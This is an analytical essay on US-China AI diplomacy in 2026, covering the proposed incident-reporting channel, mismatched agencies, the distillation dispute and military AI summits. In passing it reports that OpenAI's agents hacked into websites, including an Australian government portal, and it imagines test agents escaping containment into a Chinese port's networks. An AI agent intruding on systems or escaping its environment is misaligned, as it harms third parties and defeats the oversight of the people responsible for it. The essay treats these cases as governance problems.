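A foreign institute that wants to know where its test results would end up in China needs an answer from the Chinese government, and scientists' private contacts cannot provide one. The American and Chinese governments have been trying since 2024 to set up official talks on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. By mid-November neither government had publicly explained how the channel would work.

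### What two governments can do alone

A summit produces a public text that dozens of governments can accept, while two governments talking directly can also agree on procedures and keep the details confidential. The most useful procedure would probably be one for warning each other. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and would have to guess whether Washington had ordered it. A prompt explanation from Washington might stop them from retaliating for an accident.

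Such accidents have already happened. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it was unclear how either power would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". He thought a hotline would be a step in the right direction.

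Two governments can also discuss matters they would never put before 90 delegations, such as how a particular model got past its safeguards. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so an agreement between the two governments could change what those companies do even if no other country signed it.

Other countries would have no say in what counts as an incident and no right to a warning. In the Australian case, a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have alerted Australia to what an American company's agents were doing there. Smaller states would also lose leverage. At a summit, India or Kenya can ask for help with computing power in return for supporting a text on safety, but neither takes part in bilateral talks. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a way of testing models, countries that buy those models might have to accept it unchanged.

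### From Geneva to New York

The Geneva meeting of May 2024 had no lasting successor. Asia Society reports that the channel did not survive the change of American president, and blames this on its being run by diplomats and White House officials, without institutions that understood frontier models or had authority over them. This is only part of the explanation, since a new administration might have dropped the project however well it was staffed. The first attempt produced nothing concrete apart from the two presidents' statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024.

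Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing meeting, China announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing. The US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up.

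Olcott and colleagues found that the two governments had still held no formal AI talks by mid-September. On 7 September a reporter asked Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm that a dialogue would take place within weeks. She said only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to Phoenix Television's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？外交部回应* (2026). Trump had spoken of discussing safety guardrails with Xi, but shortly before the Washington summit he said there was no need for them. People familiar with the American government's discussions expected very little.

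At about the same time, China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main intelligence agency, published an unusually broad warning about AI that covered cyberattacks, data theft, political instability and military conflict. A person close to Chinese regulators told Olcott and colleagues that the warning was a signal to Washington that there was room to talk. The ministry may also have been addressing a domestic audience, but the timing fits the source's account.

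Officials finally discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. The Indian Express reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the talks "very successful". The American side proposed that the two countries notify each other about certain AI incidents affecting national security.

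Holding AI talks alongside trade talks took advantage of existing meetings between senior officials with access to both leaders. It also leaves the AI dialogue vulnerable to trade disputes. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses, the officials responsible for AI will also be fighting over tariffs and minerals.

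### Two accounts of the September agreement

Xi and Trump endorsed the AI dialogue and the incident channel in Washington, and each government described the result separately. The Chinese release listed AI as one of eight outcomes of the visit. Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the two countries would use the "China-US AI dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

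The White House described much the same arrangements but called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. It also said Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's summary of the Chinese release uses "artificial intelligence" throughout and mentions no agreement on terms.

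Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any human. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for the technology as a whole, including today's chatbots. The two accounts therefore seem to cover the same systems under different names. If officials wrote the American term into rules for the incident channel without defining it, a Chinese agency could argue that a break-in by an ordinary coding agent did not involve superintelligence and needed no report.

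Neither government has published a definition of an incident. In comments quoted by The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the line on each side. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements leave open what should happen after an alert.

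It is unclear how many rounds have taken place. The Chinese release mentioned a "next" round in November, which implies that the New York exchange was the first. United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* calls it the first and names Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as its chairs. But when a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the "first meeting" would take place, Mao did not correct him and referred him to the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). Her answer suggests that another part of the government, which she did not name, was in charge of the dialogue.

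### The meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November, a week before Trump left for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He said the talks would guard against shared risks and help avoid misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and confirmed the agreement on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

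The exchange on testing would be a notable step for China, which stayed out of the Bletchley Park agreement on model testing and the Seoul agreement on risk thresholds. So far, though, the promise has come from Bessent. The Chinese release in September had mentioned only an exchange of views.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel or a date for the dialogue. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship, and the plan could include AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

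American officials claimed more, with Bessent telling CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. However, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Xi's published remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but much less specific.

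Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference that day but did not publish any. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also quotes him telling a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". That was a change from September, when he had said guardrails were unnecessary. He did not say what the regulations would require.

The promised session of the dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade consultations. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, still treated it as a future event (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). It is unclear whether officials met on the 27th. If they did not, the delay would be a poor sign for a dialogue whose main advantage is supposed to be speed, though the two presidents also expect to meet in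 Miami in December at a summit of the G20, a group of large economies.

### Expertise in one agency, authority in another

Asia Society argues that the talks face a practical obstacle as well as mistrust. Neither government has a single agency that can test frontier models, assess national security threats, weigh the effects on industry, negotiate abroad and get a decision from the leadership. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap", because the officials who understand the models mostly cannot give orders and those with authority cannot evaluate a model.

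In the United States, most of the expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models, but the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot license models or stop their release. Its political position is also weak. The White House forced out CAISI's new head in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

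The security agencies have more authority but narrower concerns. Under an executive order Trump signed in June, they lead a classified process for measuring how dangerous a model's hacking skills are. Developers are encouraged to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Whatever Bessent hopes to exchange, the United States could not easily share its most important new test with China, because the benchmark is secret.

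The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can keep a public AI service off the market, which no American agency can routinely do. But China has no single body responsible for evaluating frontier risks. Its testers work at separate institutes, and Asia Society sees no sign that they have the deep access to companies that CAISI has built up.

The likely counterparts do not match well:

| Task | United States | China | Problem |
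|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the talks | Treasury, under Bessent | Vice Premier He Lifeng | Both men work mainly on trade and finance |
| Testing models | CAISI | Institutes in the China AI Safety and Development Association | A government centre would face a loose network |
| Approving public release | No agency | CAC | Only China has a regulator for this |
| Cyber threats and intelligence | National Security Agency and two civilian cyber offices | Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Each side's experts treat the other as an adversary |
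| Nuclear misuse | Energy Department and its nuclear security agency | No clear counterpart | American tests are classified |
| Industry and chips | Commerce Department | State planning commission, industry and commerce ministries | The department that restricts chips also houses CAISI |
| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry | Neither directs the testers |

Chinese institutes could be cautious about sending their results to CAISI because it is part of the Commerce Department, which wrote the November rule against renting chips to Chinese companies. Western institutes have a similar worry about results reaching China's police ministry.

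Asia Society accepts that rivalry and mistrust are fundamental, and cites the split between agencies as a reason talks may fail even when both leaders want them to succeed. It expects one to two years of work to produce several modest arrangements rather than a treaty.

Its argument is stronger for a joint standard for testing models than for warnings. A joint standard would need technical staff on both sides with the power to make companies follow it, but an official can pass on a warning without being able to evaluate a model. Bessent leads the talks with Trump's backing, and He Lifeng has his own standing with the Chinese leadership, so they could exchange simple warnings even if nobody reorganised the agencies.

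Separate agencies with a clear rule about who informs whom could work better than a single powerful one. An agency that both tests models and promotes the AI industry might be slow to report a failure that would hurt the industry.

### Where an incident report would stall

The two governments still have to decide, for example, what they would do if AI agents that an American company was testing escaped their test environment and entered the computers of a Chinese port.

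1. **The company has to notice and tell the government.** CAISI may know the model well from earlier tests, but it is not a regulator and works with developers by consent. If the company wanted to finish its own investigation first, the warning could come too late to be useful.
2. **An American agency has to decide that this is an incident China should know about.** CAISI could explain the model's behaviour and the National Security Agency could trace the intrusion. Neither clearly has the job of making that decision, and intelligence officers may object that an alert would tell China which of its networks are vulnerable.
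3. **Someone has to send the message.** Bessent is the obvious person while he leads the dialogue, but Asia Society notes that his AI staff is small and that the Treasury is not normally a major player on AI. A break-in at night would need a duty officer.
4. **The right Chinese agency has to receive it.** The foreign and commerce ministries cannot direct the security services. The CAC would probably be quicker, because Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above it. Asia Society expects the CAC's assessments of AI threats to reach the top leadership quickly.
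5. **China has to be able to check the explanation.** Its engineers would want records of what the agents did, and perhaps access to the model. American officials might take the request for an attempt to obtain the technology.

The second and fourth steps are probably the most dangerous, because an alert could be delayed while agencies argue about whose job it is. They are also the easiest to fix. Each government could name one office that is always staffed and give the other a short list of example incidents that require a call. Proving that an intrusion was accidental would be much harder, since a state that had ordered an attack would also have reason to call it an accident.

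A warning from China to the United States would face other obstacles. The CAC has more power over Chinese companies than CAISI has over American ones, but many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, points out that a developer loses most of its control over a model once others have downloaded a copy. A Chinese company might not know that someone in a third country was using its model to attack an American hospital, and Beijing would then have nothing to report.

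Zhao thinks the most practical starting points are incident notification, AI agents that escape control, and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups. Asia Society sees more promise in talks on nuclear and biological risks, because neither government wants such knowledge to spread. It considers cyber risks especially sensitive because the United States accuses China of hacking its critical infrastructure. The incident channel will probably deal mostly with cyber incidents, so the two countries have started with the subject on which they trust each other least. They may have had little choice, because the break-ins by American agents in the summer of 2026 were cyber incidents.

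### The dispute over copied models

The American accusation that Chinese companies copy American models through distillation was on the agenda before any formal dialogue began. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which can give it many of the other model's skills at a fraction of the cost. Developers often distill their own models, but American companies object when a competitor does it without permission.

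A Commerce Department official raised the matter with the CAC in July 2026 in Chengdu, on the sidelines of an APEC ministerial meeting. The Chinese side called the accusations baseless and said they ignored Chinese companies' own innovations. Olcott and colleagues attribute this account to unnamed people familiar with the talks, and neither government appears to have published its own version.

The CAC was the right agency for the Americans to approach, since it has more direct power over Chinese AI companies than any diplomat. But the Americans used the conversation to complain about commercial and security losses, and there is no report of a comparable exchange about safety. If the CAC mainly hears accusations from American officials, it may be less willing to tell them when a Chinese model fails.

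In September, the National Security Agency and other American agencies named DeepSeek and Alibaba among those responsible and said the Chinese government probably knew. The White House also threatened tough measures. A dispute between companies had become an accusation against the Chinese government, with which Washington was about to open a dialogue.

The two positions are partly compatible. A company could distil an American model and also invent better training methods, so proof of Chinese innovation would not show whether copying took place. A Chinese model may also resemble an American one because it was trained on text that other people generated with the American model and posted online. Records of accounts and queries would be better evidence than similarity between models, but the companies and agencies that hold them have reasons to keep them private.

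Distillation also makes safety testing harder to discuss. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system, which Washington can easily interpret as a request for American technology. Close cooperation between American laboratories and the US government strengthens Beijing's belief that those laboratories are part of the American security state.

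The two governments could avoid some of this by keeping distillation out of the incident channel. Complaints about copying are not urgent and can go to trade negotiators, but an AI agent loose in a power grid needs attention within hours. If American officials used the channel to report suspected copying, Chinese officials might start treating every alert as an accusation.

Bessent has made that separation harder. In the CNBC interview where he announced the military understanding, he said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, as Frudd reports. This is wrong, since OpenAI has admitted that its own agents hacked into websites. The remark is also odd because the channel with China is meant to help each country admit that its AI has caused harm.

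### Does the channel replace the summits?

The fear that the two powers will settle matters alone comes partly from their leaders' statements. At the APEC summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, yet he told Fox News that he would work with Xi on moderate rules. He seems willing to discuss rules with China that he refuses to discuss in a wider group. His government had also refused to sign the Paris declaration, though it later accepted the one from New Delhi.

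China's position has shifted as well. On 23 October foreign minister Wang Yi said that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This is in tension with his ministry's argument that a few countries should not write rules for the rest. Wang may have meant that the two would prepare ideas for the United Nations, which Beijing still calls the main channel. But a developing country that supported China's objections to small circles could reasonably ask why talks between only two countries are acceptable.

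Supporters of the bilateral channel can answer that it does things the summits never have. No summit declaration has created a hotline, and a group of 90 governments would be poorly suited to receiving reports of a break-in that is still under way. An agreement between the two powers could also make the summits more productive. For example, delegates in Geneva in June 2027 could adopt a definition of an AI incident that China and the United States had already agreed on, and add a duty to warn any country affected. Asia Society hopes that the bilateral talks will eventually help create the basis for a global organisation.

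Expectations of the talks are modest. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve discussions, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, which took part in the informal talks, told Olcott and colleagues that the growing risks would eventually force the two governments to look for common ground. If Singer is right, those risks explain why the governments keep returning to the subject, but they are no reason to expect a quick agreement.

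For now the channel supports the summits more than it replaces them, because it has produced no rules that could displace anyone else's. Incident reporting is a good use of a two-country channel as long as other countries affected by an incident also hear about it. Other governments have more to lose if the talks turn to testing. In his Caixin article, Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Britain, Japan, Singapore and the other members of the international network of safety institutes already work on that question, without China. If Beijing can discuss it with Washington directly, it will have less reason to join them, and the institutes could end up testing models against requirements that the two largest AI powers wrote without them.

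## Military AI summits as a comparison

The AI summits have largely left military AI to a separate series, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. China endorsed the first REAIM text but did not endorse the next two. Since the subject was the same each time, comparing these responses helps to test whether China decides by the host, the text or the subject.

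### The three summits

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 15–16 February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 to just over 60, depending on the account | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 9–10 September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Declined | Endorsed |
| A Coruña, Spain, 4–5 February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 since | Declined | Declined |

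None of the three texts is legally binding.

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit and South Korea co-hosted it. About 2,000 delegates came, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra, put the number of endorsing countries at more than 60 (*Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, 2023). Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

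South Korea hosted the second summit, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as co-hosts. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* reports that 96 countries took part and that China was one of 30 that attended but did not endorse the Blueprint. The hosts did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*.

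In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration on the day, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*. (The article also says that China stayed out of the 2023 text, but reports from The Hague at the time contradict this.) The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 signatories. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, notes that the declaration was the first REAIM text supported by neither China nor the United States.

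### The wording China accepted and declined

In The Hague, China and the other signatories agreed "to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when they use AI in the military (quoted in Courthouse News). This is a weak requirement, because an army could let a weapon choose its own targets and still hold an officer accountable for the result. Sterling (2023) reported in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* that human rights experts criticized the statement for not addressing AI-guided drones, "slaughterbots" that kill without human intervention, or the risk that AI could escalate a conflict.

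The Seoul Blueprint was more specific. RSIS (2025) picks out three points as potentially important:

- Humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.
- States should carry out legal reviews, in which their lawyers check whether a military system complies with international law.
- Armed forces should manage the data behind their AI systems properly.

The endorsing states also wanted to stop terrorists and other groups from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction. Lee reports in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that government representatives described the Blueprint as more "action-oriented" than the 2023 text.

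Spain wanted the third summit to turn agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures", according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026*. The signatories accepted 20 principles, including clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training for operators. They also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". That exception would let a government keep almost anything secret, yet more than half of those attending did not sign. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

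China does not appear to have publicly explained why it declined either text. The nearest thing to an explanation is its earlier recommendation at The Hague to work through the United Nations, according to South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. But China signed the Call to Action anyway, so its preference for the UN cannot by itself explain the later refusals.

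### Human control of nuclear weapons

China seems to have refused to endorse the Seoul document because of its passage on nuclear weapons. The endorsing states agreed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). GZERO Media (2024) noted at the time that the White House had already disclosed China's refusal to make such a commitment.

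Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China had declined a text containing the same basic principle two months earlier.

The Seoul wording covers "all actions" connected with using nuclear weapons, while the Lima statement covers only the decision to use them. An AI system that analyses radar data and warns a president of incoming missiles would not breach the Lima statement, even if the warning were false and left only minutes to respond, because the president would still decide whether to fire back. Under the Seoul wording, other governments could at least argue that people must stay involved in producing the warning.

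China may have preferred the narrower wording, or it may have found it easier to make the commitment to the United States alone, without also accepting legal reviews and data rules. It may also have changed its mind that autumn. The Lima statement shows that Beijing was willing to discuss the most sensitive military use of AI and to agree on a sentence about it.

Biden and Xi did not define human control or give either country a way to check the other's systems. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, was not a party to their statement.

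If Bessent is right about what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen two years later, the two countries have extended the principle from nuclear weapons to military force in general. But he described the agreement in two ways in the same interview. According to The Straits Times, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

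The two versions differ greatly because a drone's choice of one target is a military decision but hardly a major operation. Under the second version, a general could order an offensive and leave every individual strike to machines.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The Lima statement is narrower but more reliable, because its wording is public.

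Outside government, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), written by an American and a Chinese author, proposes steps for the two countries on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The UN talks on autonomous weapons show how China behaves in the kind of forum it says it prefers. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit or when. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, and that some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

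The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In November 2026 the members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the main parts were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected. By 3:30 both had been removed, and the members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

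Government experts now have two years to write this instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Løvold is much more pessimistic, because Russia and the United States can each veto any later step.

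CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also names the United States and Russia as opponents of a stronger text. Løvold does not report any Chinese objection. A month earlier, 163 states had voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The five that voted against were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). China may have voted in favour, or it may have been among the roughly 25 UN members that abstained or did not vote.

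China's willingness to discuss a ban is also less generous than it sounds, because it defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. In papers it submitted to the expert group in 2018 and 2022, it listed five basic characteristics:

1. The weapon is lethal.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, whatever the circumstances or targets.
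5. It learns from its surroundings and can expand its abilities beyond what people expected.

A ban limited to weapons that meet all five conditions would cover almost nothing an army would want, since few commanders would buy a weapon they could not switch off. Existing law already requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, so using a weapon that kills indiscriminately would already be illegal. China's 2022 paper treated autonomous weapons that stay under human control as acceptable.

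The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a much wider ban, covering unpredictable autonomous weapons and all autonomous weapons that directly target people. A drone that picks out soldiers by itself but obeys an order to return would fall under the Red Cross ban but not the Chinese one, so China could support a treaty on its own terms without giving up that drone. If the experts propose something close to the Red Cross version, China will have to accept a real restriction or oppose a UN text. It has so far been able to avoid that choice while Russia and the United States objected.

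### Host, text or subject

The choice of host does little to explain why China endorsed the 2023 text but not the 2024 one, since the Netherlands and South Korea helped to organise both summits. China's relations with either country could have worsened in between. Britain had also joined as a co-host, but China had signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain after the Hague summit.

The military subject matter does not explain the change either, because China has accepted two statements on military AI, one in The Hague and one in Lima. It may still be more cautious about military AI than civilian AI.

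The content of the texts is the explanation that best fits China's choices. China endorsed the most general of the three REAIM texts and declined the two more specific ones, much as it signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Its narrow definition of autonomous weapons also supports this explanation, since a rule using that definition would have so little effect on real weapons that it would barely constrain China.

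Three summits are too few to settle the matter, though. Each text was more specific than the last, so growing military rivalry or a general loss of interest in the series could also explain the sequence. A host could test these explanations by offering China another general text, but that may never happen, because RSIS doubts there will be a fourth summit.

The United States endorsed the first two REAIM texts but declined the third, a year after it refused to sign in Paris. This makes it harder to attribute the refusals to distrust of the West, because Beijing's complaint that Western powers write the rules cannot explain why the strongest of those powers refused. Delegates in A Coruña told Reuters that Washington's quarrels with its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign.

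Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each sees the need for restrictions but fears limiting itself while its adversaries do not. His explanation could apply to both China and the United States, and it is plausible because they have the most military AI to restrict, but neither government has given this reason. China may also distrust Western hosts. The American refusal shows that a major power can have other reasons to decline, but it does not rule out distrust in China's case.

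Unlike China, its partners Pakistan, Kenya and Senegal endorsed the Spanish text. All three are founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Pakistan, a friend of Beijing, evidently did not regard the text as a Western project it had to avoid.
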